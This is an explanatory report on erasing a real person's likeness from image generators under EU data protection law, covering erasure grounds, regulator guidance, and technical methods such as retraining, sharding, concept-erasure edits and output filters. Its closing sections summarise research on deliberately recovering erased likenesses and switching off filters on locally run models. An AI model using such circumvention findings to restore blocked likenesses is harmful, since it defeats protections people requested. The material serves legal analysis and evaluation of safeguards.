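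### When a face is biometric data

Article 9 forbids companies to process certain sensitive types of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, so legitimate interests are not enough for processing them. These types include biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A face-recognition template meets the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14). According to recital 51, a photograph is biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that allow unique identification.

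A learned identity is harder to classify. Training is technical processing, and the resulting weights capture a person's facial features. But a template helps identify an unknown face, while a generator produces a face from a name. Somebody could use a generated picture and a face-recognition system to find the person in a crowd, but they could do the same with an ordinary photograph, and recital 51 does not treat a photograph as biometric data just because this is possible.

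Even if a learned identity met the definition of biometric data, Article 9 would apply only if the company processed it in order to identify her, which a company offering an illustration tool does not do. The Court of Justice has held that a company's intentions do not matter under Article 9, but those cases were not about biometric data, for which the purpose is part of the rule's wording. So a learned identity is probably ordinary personal data. That changes if the developer uses face recognition to sort its training pictures by person, or creates a template to test the violinist's complaint.

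Photographs can also be sensitive because they show, for example, that someone uses a wheelchair or prays at a mosque. According to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Court of Justice treats information as health data if somebody could infer a person's state of health from it. If a company collects a mixed set of data as a whole, one sensitive item can bring the entire set under the ban. The ban exempts data that people have clearly made public themselves, but not what a friend posts about them. Read literally, these rules would prohibit almost any large collection of scraped photographs.

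The Cologne court and the EDPB both try to limit the Article 9 ban on processing sensitive data by relying on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines that applied the ban only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Cologne court concluded that, where a developer does not seek out sensitive data, the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal, so a person who never learns that their picture is in the set gets no protection from Article 9. The EDPB is stricter and gives the developer duties from the start. The sensitive data must have got in by accident despite precautions, and the developer must filter before collecting, delete what it finds afterwards, make extraction from the model difficult and keep monitoring the output.

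### People who enrol their own likeness

Consent is realistic when people offer their own face through an account, because the service can ask each person about a particular use and let them change their mind. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, had a feature called cameos. Users made a short recording of their face and voice, which also verified their identity, and chose who could put them in videos. They could later withdraw that permission or remove videos in which they appeared.

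Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. If the service uses a face template to check who is enrolling, it also needs explicit consent for that check.

The effect of withdrawing consent depends on where the service keeps the likeness. If it uses the recording as a reference image, or stores the face in a small separate file such as a LoRA, it can delete that recording or file. If it has also trained its general model on the recording, the face may remain in the weights after the user has left. French guidance allows for this. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that does not keep identifying details solely to let people withdraw consent, which is acceptable if it told them in advance, for instance, that it could not erase their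 data from the model, and they agreed. A service that wants to offer a real right of withdrawal would do better to keep enrolled faces out of its general training.

Enrolment also protects only people who are asked for consent. If the same service's model has learned the violinist's face from the web, the model holds her likeness without her consent, however carefully the service treats its users.

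### Grounds for erasure

Article 17 does not let people erase data simply because they would like to. The violinist needs one of its grounds, and these are the ones most likely to help somebody in her position:

- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- She withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis.
- She objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
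- The company processed the data unlawfully.

Two further grounds cover data that another law requires the company to erase and data that an online service collected from a child.

The violinist never consented, so her best grounds are objection and unlawful processing. To object, she has to give reasons that relate to her own situation. In its 2024 consultation draft, the CNIL gave as examples compromising photographs and things a person said online as a minor. Its current guidance adds false output that could harm a person, such as a false claim that they committed a crime. The violinist could say that users have made degrading pictures of her, or that concert promoters have mistaken generated pictures for real ones. The company then has to show "compelling" reasons, which is more than it needed to start training. Its general interest in selling a good image generator might be enough to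 provide a legal basis for training but not to override her objection.

A person whose data was processed unlawfully from the start does not need personal reasons to have it erased. The grounds for erasure overlap in practice, because a company that kept her name in the captions without needing it may have failed the necessity condition and so lost its legal basis.

Under Article 17(3), a company can also refuse to erase data to the extent that keeping it is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or research and archiving that erasure would seriously impair. A company running a commercial generator will most often rely on freedom of expression and information.

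### A politician's request and a private person's

A government minister might also ask the company to make its model unable to reproduce her face. Voters have an interest in seeing, discussing and mocking the people who govern them. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a person's privacy rights generally outweigh the public's interest in search results for their name, but that a role in public life can reverse this. The CNIL applies similar reasoning to models. In its example, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase their data. The developer may in principle refuse, because the model properly informs users about public figures' functions and retraining it would be very expensive.

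The example only partly applies to pictures. A language model can give true information about a minister, such as her office and party, but a generated photograph of her at a meeting that never happened gives none. Satire is a better argument for keeping her face in the model, but the exception covers only what is necessary for free expression, and a cartoonist can draw her by hand or use a reference image. The minister's case for erasure is also much stronger if users make sexual pictures of her, because holding public office does not give the public an interest in those. The company could therefore be entitled to keep her face in the weights but still have to block such pictures.

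The violinist has a stronger claim than the minister because she holds no public office, although her concert career gives the public some interest in her. The schoolteacher would have the strongest claim, since the public has hardly any interest in strangers being able to generate her face. But a general model learns the faces of people who appear in hundreds of captioned pictures, and many of them are public figures. The law therefore tends to give the best claims to people whose faces are least likely to be in the weights. Exceptions include a private person whose photograph the model has memorised and somebody whose acquaintance has fine-tuned a model on their pictures. In the second case, deleting the fine-tuned file is easy as well as legally justified.

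### What the CNIL accepts when retraining costs too much

The CNIL has given the most practical advice on requests that concern the model itself. It recommends that the company tell the violinist whether it has understood her request to cover the training data, the model or both. If the company still has its training data, it may help to look for her there first and then test whether the model has retained anything. The company should give her the results in an understandable form, including examples of output that contains her data. If testing finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the company should tell her so, and the schoolteacher would probably receive the same answer.

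If the company finds the violinist's likeness, it must decide what response is proportionate. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm their disclosure could cause against the difficulty of the remedy, the computing power, staff and money it requires, and its environmental impact. It contrasts the public figure with a person whose insurance claim was used to train a model for insurers. If the model outputs details of the settlement when users ask certain questions, the developer must in principle offer a solution.

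The CNIL regards retraining without the person's data as the most effective remedy. A company can handle several requests in one round of retraining. The GDPR's deadlines still apply, so if the company cannot retrain within one month, or three in complex cases, it may use filters until the next version is ready.

If retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters instead, provided the company shows that they are effective and that people cannot get round them. It prefers general rules, such as detecting and masking personal data wherever the product is not meant to produce them, to a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist has to be kept secure, and blocking only certain people can reveal who they are. For an image generator, a general rule might be to refuse realistic pictures of any named person who is not a public figure.

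If the violinist accepts a filter, her likeness stays in the weights and the company continues to process it. The CNIL presents this as a temporary compromise, and warns that if methods for removing data improve, companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

The current text is less strict on companies than the consultation draft of July 2024. The draft asked developers to consider retraining unless it was disproportionate, which depended mainly on the sensitivity of the data and the risk to people, and did not offer output filters as an alternative. It also required companies that scraped the web to keep the address of each page. The current text says that the GDPR does not go into that much detail. A company must document its sources well enough to respect people's rights, but it may be able to tell the violinist only which sources it used overall. This makes it harder for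 her to find out which pictures the model learned her face from.

### What an authority can order after unlawful training

The violinist can also complain to a data protection authority, which can enforce her request and can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked. For unlawful training, the EDPB lists measures of increasing severity: a fine, a temporary restriction, erasure of part of the training set, and, if that is not possible, erasure of the whole set or the model. The authority has to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the company could remedy the violation by retraining the model, so deletion of a widely used model is a last resort.

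How unlawful training affects a model's later use depends on whether personal data remain in the weights and who runs the model. If the data remain and the developer runs the model itself, an order to delete them also stops the developer from using them in its product. Without such an order, the unlawful training does not automatically make the later use unlawful, but it counts against the developer in a new balancing test.

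If another company runs the model, that company is responsible for its own processing. The furniture maker with a copy on its server should have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found a violation. The check must be more thorough when the risk is higher, and the furniture maker's menu of sofas poses little risk. If a regulator had publicly condemned the developer's training, the furniture maker could not claim ignorance.

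Even if the weights are anonymous and the GDPR therefore does not cover the model's later operation, the authority can still take corrective measures over the unlawful training. The EDPB refers here to its general list of corrective measures, which includes deleting the model, but it does not discuss whether deleting an anonymous model would be proportionate. National law can add consequences. Italy, for example, prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

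An American regulator has required a company to delete its models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition technology. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused it of misleading customers about face recognition and about deleting the photographs of people who closed their accounts. A settlement finalised in 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the face templates it had made without express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. The case was brought under consumer protection law, so the agency did not have to decide whether the models contained personal data. The models were also specialised products built partly from the company's own customers' photographs. Deleting a general image generator would take away a tool that many people use for purposes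 unrelated to the violinist, which makes a less drastic remedy more likely in her case.

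## Methods for removing a likeness

Suppose the company accepts that its model can draw the violinist and that it has to change this. The most thorough remedy, and by far the most expensive, is to retrain the model without her pictures. A cheaper one is to edit the trained weights so that her name no longer leads to her face. The cheapest is to leave the weights alone and block her name or her picture. What follows concerns general models, because if the likeness is in a fine-tuned copy or a separate LoRA file, the holder can delete that copy or file.

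### Retraining without the person's pictures

The company can delete the violinist's pictures from the training set and train a new model from scratch. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, Shrishak treats this as the method that effectively carries out the right to erasure. It works well for small models but is expensive for large ones, and it is possible only if the company still has its training data.

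Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data from which it had filtered explicit pictures. The training took 150,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost $300,000 at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. Retraining also removes only what the developer has found. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 risky prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector found 796 pictures with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and still found 417 from version 2.0.

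For a face, a few missed pictures matter less. If the company finds 380 of the violinist's 400 pictures, the remaining 20 will probably be too few for the new model to learn her face, unless it memorises one of them. Deleting 400 pictures out of billions should also have no visible effect on anything else the model draws, an advantage that none of the cheaper edits to a finished model has.

### Training in shards

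A developer can prepare for erasure requests by training in parts. The best-known way is SISA, which stands for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated:

1. The developer divides the training set into shards, so that each picture is in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. It can also cut a shard into slices, add them one at a time, and save the weights after each slice.
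3. It combines the answers of the separate models into one.
4. When someone asks for erasure, it retrains only the model whose shard held the data, starting from the weights it saved before the slice in question.

With 20 equal shards, retraining on one would take 7,500 GPU-hours instead of 150,000. But the scheme suits image generators poorly. Classifiers' answers can be combined by majority vote, whereas 20 generators' noise estimates would have to be averaged at every step, so each picture would take about 20 times as much computation. Each generator would also have trained on only a twentieth of the pictures.

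The violinist's 400 pictures are also a problem because there are so many. If the developer assigns pictures to the 20 shards at random, the chance that a particular shard contains none of hers is 0.95^400, or about one in a billion. Every shard would need retraining, so sharding would save no computation. The schoolteacher's three pictures would affect about 2.9 shards on average.

The developer can avoid this by putting all of a person's pictures in the same shard. Shrishak similarly suggests putting the data most likely to attract requests in one shard. Either way, the developer has to work out who is in the pictures before training. For pictures without a name, that means running face recognition on people who have made no request.

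### Fine-tuning a name away

Unlearning in the strict sense changes a finished model so that nobody could tell it from one trained without the person's records. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers, define it formally. Let A(D) be the finished model and A(D′) the comparison model, as before, and let U be the unlearning procedure. Then for every set S of possible models,

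P(U(A(D)) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + ζ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and ζ are both 0, the unlearning is exact, and in practice this means retraining. Larger values allow a larger difference. For large neural networks, one way to reach such a guarantee is to train further on the remaining data while adding random noise.

Concept erasure aims only to stop a model from drawing a named thing on request. The developer edits the model's weights, with no guarantee that the result resembles the comparison model. The developer doesn't have to find the training pictures, which helps when there are hundreds of them under several spellings of the name.

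Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, needs only the name. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy towards this target:

n_new(x, c, t) ← n_old(x, t) − η · [ n_old(x, c, t) − n_old(x, t) ]

- *x* is a partly drawn picture and *t* its noise level.
- *c* is the text to erase, here the violinist's name.
- n_old(x, t) is the frozen model's estimate of the noise without any prompt.
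- n_old(x, c, t) is its estimate with her name as the prompt.
- The difference in brackets is therefore the push that her name gives to the picture.
- *η* sets how strongly training reverses that push.
- n_new(x, c, t) is the estimate that the second copy should learn to give for her name.

Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen model estimates 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 with her name, a shift of 0.20. With *η* = 1 the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the edited model moves as far away from her face as the original moved towards it. Generators normally amplify this shift to make a picture follow its prompt, and ESD trains the opposite shift into the weights.

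Training takes 1,000 small updates and doesn't require any photographs of her. In each update, the second copy partly draws a picture from her name, the frozen copy makes its two estimates, and the program adjusts the second copy towards the target.

The developer also chooses which weights to train. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, which link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture, so the edit acts mainly when her name appears in the prompt. ESD-u trains all the other layers and weakens the concept whatever the prompt says. It might therefore also stop a description of her orchestra and instrument from producing her face, but it does more damage to other concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, other painters' styles changed too, while ESD-x left them almost intact. Their tests covered styles, nudity and objects, and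 later researchers applied the method to faces.

### Rewriting the layers that link words to pictures

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a single calculation. Before drawing, a text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, *c*. Each cross-attention layer multiplies this list by two tables of weights. One result, the key, determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and the other, the value, determines what it contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes a new table W to replace each old one, by minimising

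Σ(i in E) ‖W·cᵢ − W_old·cᵢ*‖² + Σ(j in P) ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

E is the list of concepts to erase, and cᵢ* is what each should turn into. If the violinist's name is cᵢ and "a woman" is cᵢ*, the first sum is small when the new table treats her name as the old one treated "a woman". P is the list of concepts to preserve, and the second sum is small when the new table treats them as before. The best W has an exact formula:

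W = [ Σ(E) W_old·cᵢ*·cᵢᵀ + Σ(P) W_old·cⱼ·cⱼᵀ ] · [ Σ(E) cᵢ·cᵢᵀ + Σ(P) cⱼ·cⱼᵀ ]⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) develops the method further so that the new tables contain many zeros. It describes a version with a third sum, which also helps to preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse at the end of the formula exists.

Because the lists of numbers for different names overlap in practice, particularly for people who share a first name, W cannot satisfy both sums perfectly, and the formula gives a compromise. The method directly protects only what the developer has put in P. The likeness of a cellist who is missing from P may change along with the violinist's.

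The compromise worsens as E grows. Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest. They measured picture quality by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are closer. The score was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 after erasing 100 artists and 72.40 after erasing 500. With 500 erased, the pictures also no longer matched their prompts well. The experiment erased painters' styles, so the limit for faces may be different.

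UCE changes how the model processes the violinist's name. The other layers, which generate the image, are unchanged, so any information they hold about her features may remain. Testing is needed to determine whether such an edit lasts.

### Erasing a hundred people at once

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE*, a three-step method, to remove up to 100 people from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. They noticed that erasing a name is not enough, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In "a photo of Bill Clinton walking", the numbers for "walking" also carry some information about Clinton, which MACE is designed to deal with.

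MACE first applies a formula much like UCE's to the words around the name, so that "walking" in a prompt about Clinton has the same effect as in a prompt about an unspecified person. It then trains a small LoRA for each person, using eight pictures that the model itself generates, to stop the name from affecting the part of the picture where the person appears. Finally, a second formula merges the hundred LoRAs into the model without the interference that simple averaging causes.

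In its second stage, MACE uses a LoRA that acts mainly on the later steps of generation. The early steps produce a vague outline that could become anyone, and the identity appears only later. If the LoRA changes the early steps, erasing Paul Walker can also affect Paul Wesley.

For the test, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom an automatic detector recognised in more than 99% of the original model's portraits, and erased 100 of those celebrities from the model.

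| Version | Erased people still recognised | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| MACE | 4.31% | 84.56% |
| MACE without the focus on later steps | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| MACE with simple averaging of the LoRAs and no such focus | 0.08% | 32.16% |

The last version erases likenesses far better than the others, but it also ruins two thirds of the portraits of people who did not ask to be removed. The full method still lowers results for the other celebrities by about nine percentage points. Its combined score fell as the number of people erased rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this decline could make it impossible to erase thousands. *Set You Straight* (2025) reports a better balance between erasing some people and preserving others than the earlier methods it compares on the same 200 people.

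### Methods for current models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is several generations old. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a different network design and predict velocity, the direction from noise to picture, instead of the noise. Older erasure methods need adapting to these models, and the adapted versions often work less well.

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, developed a method for these models. Like ESD, it trains one copy of the model against a frozen one, but it gives the copy two signals at once. It minimises

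max(0, d₊ − η·d₋)

where d₊ is the distance between the edited model's velocity for the name and the frozen model's velocity for a harmless replacement such as "a woman", and d₋ is the distance between the edited model's velocity for the name and the frozen model's for the same name. Training thus pulls the drawing towards the replacement and pushes it away from the person. It uses only the first few steps of each drawing. MACE avoids those steps for the sake of other people with similar names, and no test has yet compared the two choices on the same model.

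Grebe and colleagues erased the likenesses of Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel from FLUX.1 [dev] in separate edits, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify who was in the generated images. To measure how much the edits damaged other likenesses, they also generated images of Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. EraseFlow, listed in the table, is an earlier method from another group.

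| Method | Einstein recognised | Other three, after Einstein's removal | Merkel recognised | Other three, after Merkel's removal | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| ESD | 1% | 55% | 0% | 68% | 6 min 27 s |
| UCE | 0% | 77% | 0% | 73% | 12 s |
| EraseFlow | 2% | 58% | 0% | 17% | 5 min 15 s |
| GEM | 1% | 83% | 0% | 75% | 1 min 23 s |

All four methods remove the person almost completely, but they differ in how well the model can still depict other people. Even with the best method, removing one person makes the model fail to depict Mandela, Clinton or Obama in about one picture in five. GEM's lead over UCE is small, and gaps of six and two percentage points could be chance because each average comes from 300 pictures.

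Grebe and colleagues measured general picture quality, using FID, only after erasing nudity and gore, which are broader edits than removing a likeness. After nudity was erased, GEM's pictures differed more from the original model's (FID 8.20) than UCE's did (2.47), but UCE had hardly reduced the nudity. Grebe and colleagues did not test whether someone could get round the edits.

Many services run faster versions of a model that draw a picture in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that older methods work poorly on these versions because they rely on errors in the noise estimate over a long series of steps. Their method, CePU, uses pairs of pictures, one of the celebrity and one with the same layout but without the celebrity's features, and trains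 the model to prefer the second. It measures the preference by how closely the model's predictions agree at neighbouring noise levels, the property that lets a fast model skip steps. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's other outputs.

A detector recognised Angelina Jolie in 61% of pictures from DreamShaper 8, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, and in none after the model was edited with CePU. The recognition rate for other celebrities fell from 68% to 55%, compared with 26% after UCE and 20% after ESD-x. Other pictures also changed little. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical, and CePU scored 0.029 against 0.108 for ESD-x. The edit took about 15 minutes on one GPU. On DreamShaper 7, CePU left Jolie recognisable in 19% of pictures, so a company can't assume that a method will work as well on its next model.

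Other recent work tries to limit the damage that erasing one person does to pictures of other people. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes this damage to the general knowledge of faces that all identities share, and separates the person's own features from it before editing. When it erased Bruce Lee, the FID (lower is better) for pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.89, against 13.11 with an earlier method. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers pictures of two people, where most methods either spoil the whole picture or fail to remove the target. A company would need such a method if a user asked for a picture of the violinist beside her conductor.

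*TEA* (2026) changes only the text encoder. With ten celebrities erased, the detector recognised them in under 1% of pictures, and recognition of other people fell from 89.8% in the original model to 82.6%. Another method, GLoCE, adds a small module for each erased person that switches on only when that person's features appear. It preserved other people better, but the erased celebrities were still recognised 5.2% of the time. *TEA* also found that part of the apparent success of some older methods comes from producing pictures with no face.

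If a model's weights are public, the location of the edit matters, because anyone who downloads the model can restore the original text encoder or detach an added module. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) therefore replace a narrow layer that all text information must pass through to reach the generator. The replacement does the same job using separate features that a developer can switch off one by one. It works on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity, which builds pictures at successively larger scales. It also remains effective when removal requests arrive one after another, which tends to degrade formula-based edits. They tested it on styles and objects, so its effect on faces is unknown.

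### Faces without a name

All these edits start from a name, but some generators don't use names. A face generator may instead turn a photograph into a point in its internal space and use that point to redraw the same face at other angles. *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces GUIDE, a method that removes a person from such a generator using a single picture.

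GUIDE first finds a substitute point for the violinist's face, in the direction of the generator's average face. Then it adjusts the weights so that her point produces what the substitute point produced before. The training error measures how much the two outputs differ in the generator's internal features, in how the pictures look, and in the faces according to a face-recognition system. GUIDE also changes what nearby points produce, because another photograph of her would land close to the first. For the same reason, the later *LEGATO* (2026) tests its results on other photographs of the same person.

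GUIDE badly damages other faces when it removes several people. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives each removed person a different substitute face and protects the weights that matter most for similar faces. Sixty participants tried to match generated pictures to the originals, and they usually failed to match erased people with either method. They matched people the generator should have kept 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE.

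SUGAR can remove up to 200 people, but its pictures of the people it retains change more as removals accumulate. For one set of faces, the average face-match score between a retained person's pictures before and after removal was 0.57 with one person removed and 0.36 with 50 removed. SUGAR also gives each removed person a different substitute face, which helps hide who asked to be removed. If a generator returns the same average face for all of them, anyone can upload a photograph and find out whether that person made a request.

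Two recent methods address likenesses generated from reference images. *IREU* (2026) edits the part of a portrait generator that reads the uploaded photograph, so that a photograph of the violinist produces someone else's face. *PIU* (2026) similarly retrains a few layers of Arc2Face, which generates faces directly from a face-recognition template.

If a model never learned a person's face, its weights contain nothing about her, and it can draw her only when a user supplies her face. Editing the weights to remove her likeness makes the model treat her face differently from all others, so the weights then depend on her photograph. A filter outside the weights may be a better way to handle uploaded faces.

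### Output filters and blocked names

The simplest filter checks each prompt against a list of names and blocks any that contain a listed name. It costs almost nothing to run, and the company can add the violinist's name within minutes. But it also blocks prompts about anyone who shares her name, and it misses descriptions, nicknames, misspellings and uploads without a name.

A second kind of filter checks the finished image, using a face-recognition system to convert each generated face into a template and compare it with the templates of people on the list. This works however the likeness arose, including from a reference image or by accident. But the company has to keep a biometric template of each person on the list for as long as it wants to block their likeness, and the system makes more errors for some groups than for others.

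Some methods act between these two points, steering the image as the model generates it. SAFREE, which Patel and colleagues tested, needs no training. It removed Jolie completely from DreamShaper 8's pictures and left Brad Pitt recognisable in 9%, but it changed unrelated pictures about nine times as much as CePU did.

These measures leave the weights unchanged, so they work only where the company runs the model itself. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out explicit pictures, but users who ran the model on their own computers could easily switch it off. Whether data protection law accepts such a measure as an answer to an erasure request is a separate question.

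### Prevention before and during training

Keeping a likeness out of a model is easier than removing it. Deleting duplicate pictures from the training data makes the model less likely to reproduce a picture exactly, but does not rule it out. It also does little to stop the model from learning what a person looks like, because 400 different photographs of the violinist are not duplicates.

Removing her name from the captions does more to keep the model from learning her identity, and the developer can do this for everyone outside a list of public figures. But the remaining text may still identify her, for instance as her orchestra's leader, and the model can still memorize a photograph that appears hundreds of times and link it to the new caption.

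A developer could also limit the training data to, say, 50 captioned pictures per person, well below the few hundred that Verma and colleagues found a model needs to learn a face. Newer models may need fewer, and to count correctly the developer has to recognise when different names refer to the same person.

Blurring faces in the training pictures removes the facial detail a model would otherwise learn. A general image generator trained only on blurred faces would draw blurred faces, so blurring every face suits models for subjects such as furniture or landscapes. For a general generator, developers can blur only certain pictures, such as street scenes and photographs of people who have objected. If the caption of a blurred picture still names the person, the model may learn to draw that person blurred.

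People can also alter their own photographs before posting them. Tools such as Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak add an invisible or barely visible pattern that maximizes a generator's training error on that picture. Zhang and colleagues' *SoK* found that these patterns are often fragile when developers use common training techniques. The patterns also don't protect pictures already online, and a concertgoer who photographs the violinist is unlikely to add one.

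Differential privacy is the only preventive measure here with a mathematical guarantee, but its standard form does little for somebody with hundreds of pictures in the training data. To limit one person's total influence, the developer has to treat all of that person's pictures as a single record, cap their joint effect on the weights and add noise in proportion to that cap. This again requires knowing which pictures show the same person.

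Differential privacy makes each person's influence on a model small but not zero, so Shrishak describes combining it with a schedule for retiring models. The company deletes a person's data on request but keeps using the model. It replaces the model once enough requests have accumulated for the deleted data's combined influence to matter.

### Which method suits which route

Before choosing a removal method, the violinist's company needs to know how the model came to depict her, because most methods help with only one or two of the ways this can happen.

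| Method | Memorised photograph | Learned identity | Fine-tuned model | Reference image | Chance or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the pictures | Removes it | Removes it if the company finds nearly all the pictures | Deleting the file is enough | No effect | No effect |
| SISA | As retraining, cheaper if few shards are affected | Cheaper only if the pictures share a shard | Deleting the file is enough | No effect | No effect |
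| ESD, UCE, MACE, GEM, CePU | May leave other prompts that work | Their main use | Possible, but deleting is simpler | No effect as a rule | No effect on chance |
| GUIDE, SUGAR, IREU, PIU | Designed for faces, not for one picture | Only in generators that work from a face | Not their purpose | IREU and PIU block the uploaded face | No effect |
| Blocked names | Stops prompts with the name | Stops prompts with the name | Only on the company's own service | Little effect | Little effect |
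| Face check on finished pictures | Stops it | Stops it | Only on the company's own service | Stops it | Also blocks innocent resemblances |
| Removing duplicates | Reduces the risk | Little effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Captions without names | Reduces access by name | Prevents most of it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Differential privacy | Strong protection if the picture occurs once | Weak, unless it covers the whole person | No effect | No effect | No effect |

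### One request and ten thousand

Removing only the violinist's likeness would take 150,000 GPU-hours by retraining the full model, 7,500 by retraining one of 20 shards, and less than a minute and a half with a GEM edit. No company would retrain the full model for one person if it could avoid it.

If a company received ten thousand removal requests and retrained separately for each, it would need 1.5 billion GPU-hours. If it left all ten thousand people out of one new model, it would need 15 GPU-hours per person, which would cost 30 dollars at the assumed price. For a company that was going to train a new version anyway, the only added cost would be finding the pictures.

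Sharding loses its advantage quickly. With 20 shards and each person's pictures kept in a single shard, 60 requests spread at random would leave fewer than one shard unaffected on average, so the company would be retraining nearly everything.

Even many edits take little computing time. Ten thousand consecutive GEM edits would take one GPU less than ten days, and UCE would take a day and a half. The obstacle to editing at this scale is the damage it does. UCE's image quality collapsed somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists, and MACE's performance had already declined at 100 celebrities. One GEM edit reduced recognition of three other famous people to between 75% and 83%. If each further edit reduced recognition by the same proportion, even at the 83% rate, only about 16% would remain after ten edits.

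A face filter meets a different limit. Ten thousand templates of 512 numbers each take up about 20 megabytes, and comparing a face with all of them takes a fraction of a second. But each comparison can go wrong. At the false-match rate of 0.003% that NIST uses in its tests, a check against the violinist's template alone would wrongly block three pictures in 100,000. If errors are independent, a check against ten thousand templates would wrongly block

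1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000 ≈ 26%

of pictures that show one face. To bring this down to 1%, the company would have to set a threshold at which only one comparison in a million goes wrong, and the filter would then let more real likenesses through. A large company could combine the methods by filtering each new name and face at once, editing the weights for the few people at greatest risk, and leaving everyone on the list out of the next model.

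## Checking a removal, and copies already released

After the company reports that it has removed her likeness, the violinist types her name again, and the generator draws a woman she has never seen. Three things could explain this. The company may have trained a new model without her pictures, so that the weights hold nothing about her face. It may have edited the old weights so that her name no longer produces her face, although the weights could still produce it in other ways. Or it may have left the weights alone and put a filter around them. She cannot tell which from the pictures, but her face could return much more easily in some cases than in others.

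### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, distinguishes removal from suppression. Removal means that the data have no influence on the model, which in practice requires training without them. Suppression makes unwanted output less likely, either by changing the finished model or by adding filters to the system around it. By these definitions, ESD, UCE, MACE and the other editing methods suppress a likeness, although researchers call this concept erasure.

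Removing pictures from a training set also doesn't guarantee that the model can't reproduce their subject. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but these included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a character that looks very like him. A company removing a person's pictures also has to decide which ones to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether it should include family photographs that show other people, or pictures with the person in the background.

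They also object that researchers tend to judge unlearning by prompting the model and checking its output. A model can stop giving an answer and still retain the information behind it.

### How often erased people came back

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports an early test of seven erasure methods. When prompts named an erased person, a celebrity detector still recognised that person in 8.15% of the pictures on average. The figure rose to 67.13% when the researchers tried to get round the edits.

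Such figures need a control, because testers who supply the model with information about a person may get a likeness that the weights alone could not have produced. Applying the same procedure to people the model never learned would show how much of the likeness came from the information the testers supplied.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that developed MACE, compared erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in 0% to 4.4% of pictures, depending on the method. When the researchers deliberately probed for it, it appeared in 71.2% of pictures after UCE, 65.9% after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u. Two more drastic methods held it to 6.3% and 0.6%, but they also made the model worse at producing other concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated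 concepts in about 52% of their pictures, compared with 75% after UCE.

One explanation for this trade-off is that edits can have two different effects. Some steer the model away from a concept but leave its knowledge largely intact, while others make the concept unlikely, along with neighbouring concepts. No single probe reliably distinguishes the two effects. With one method, the concept appeared in 6.3% of pictures under one probe and 21.2% under another.

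The most recent figures for people come from *TEA*, which compared six methods of erasing ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often deliberate attempts to recover their likenesses succeeded.

| Method | Harder test (50 pictures) | Milder test (250 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 16% |
| UCE | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | 38% | 14% |
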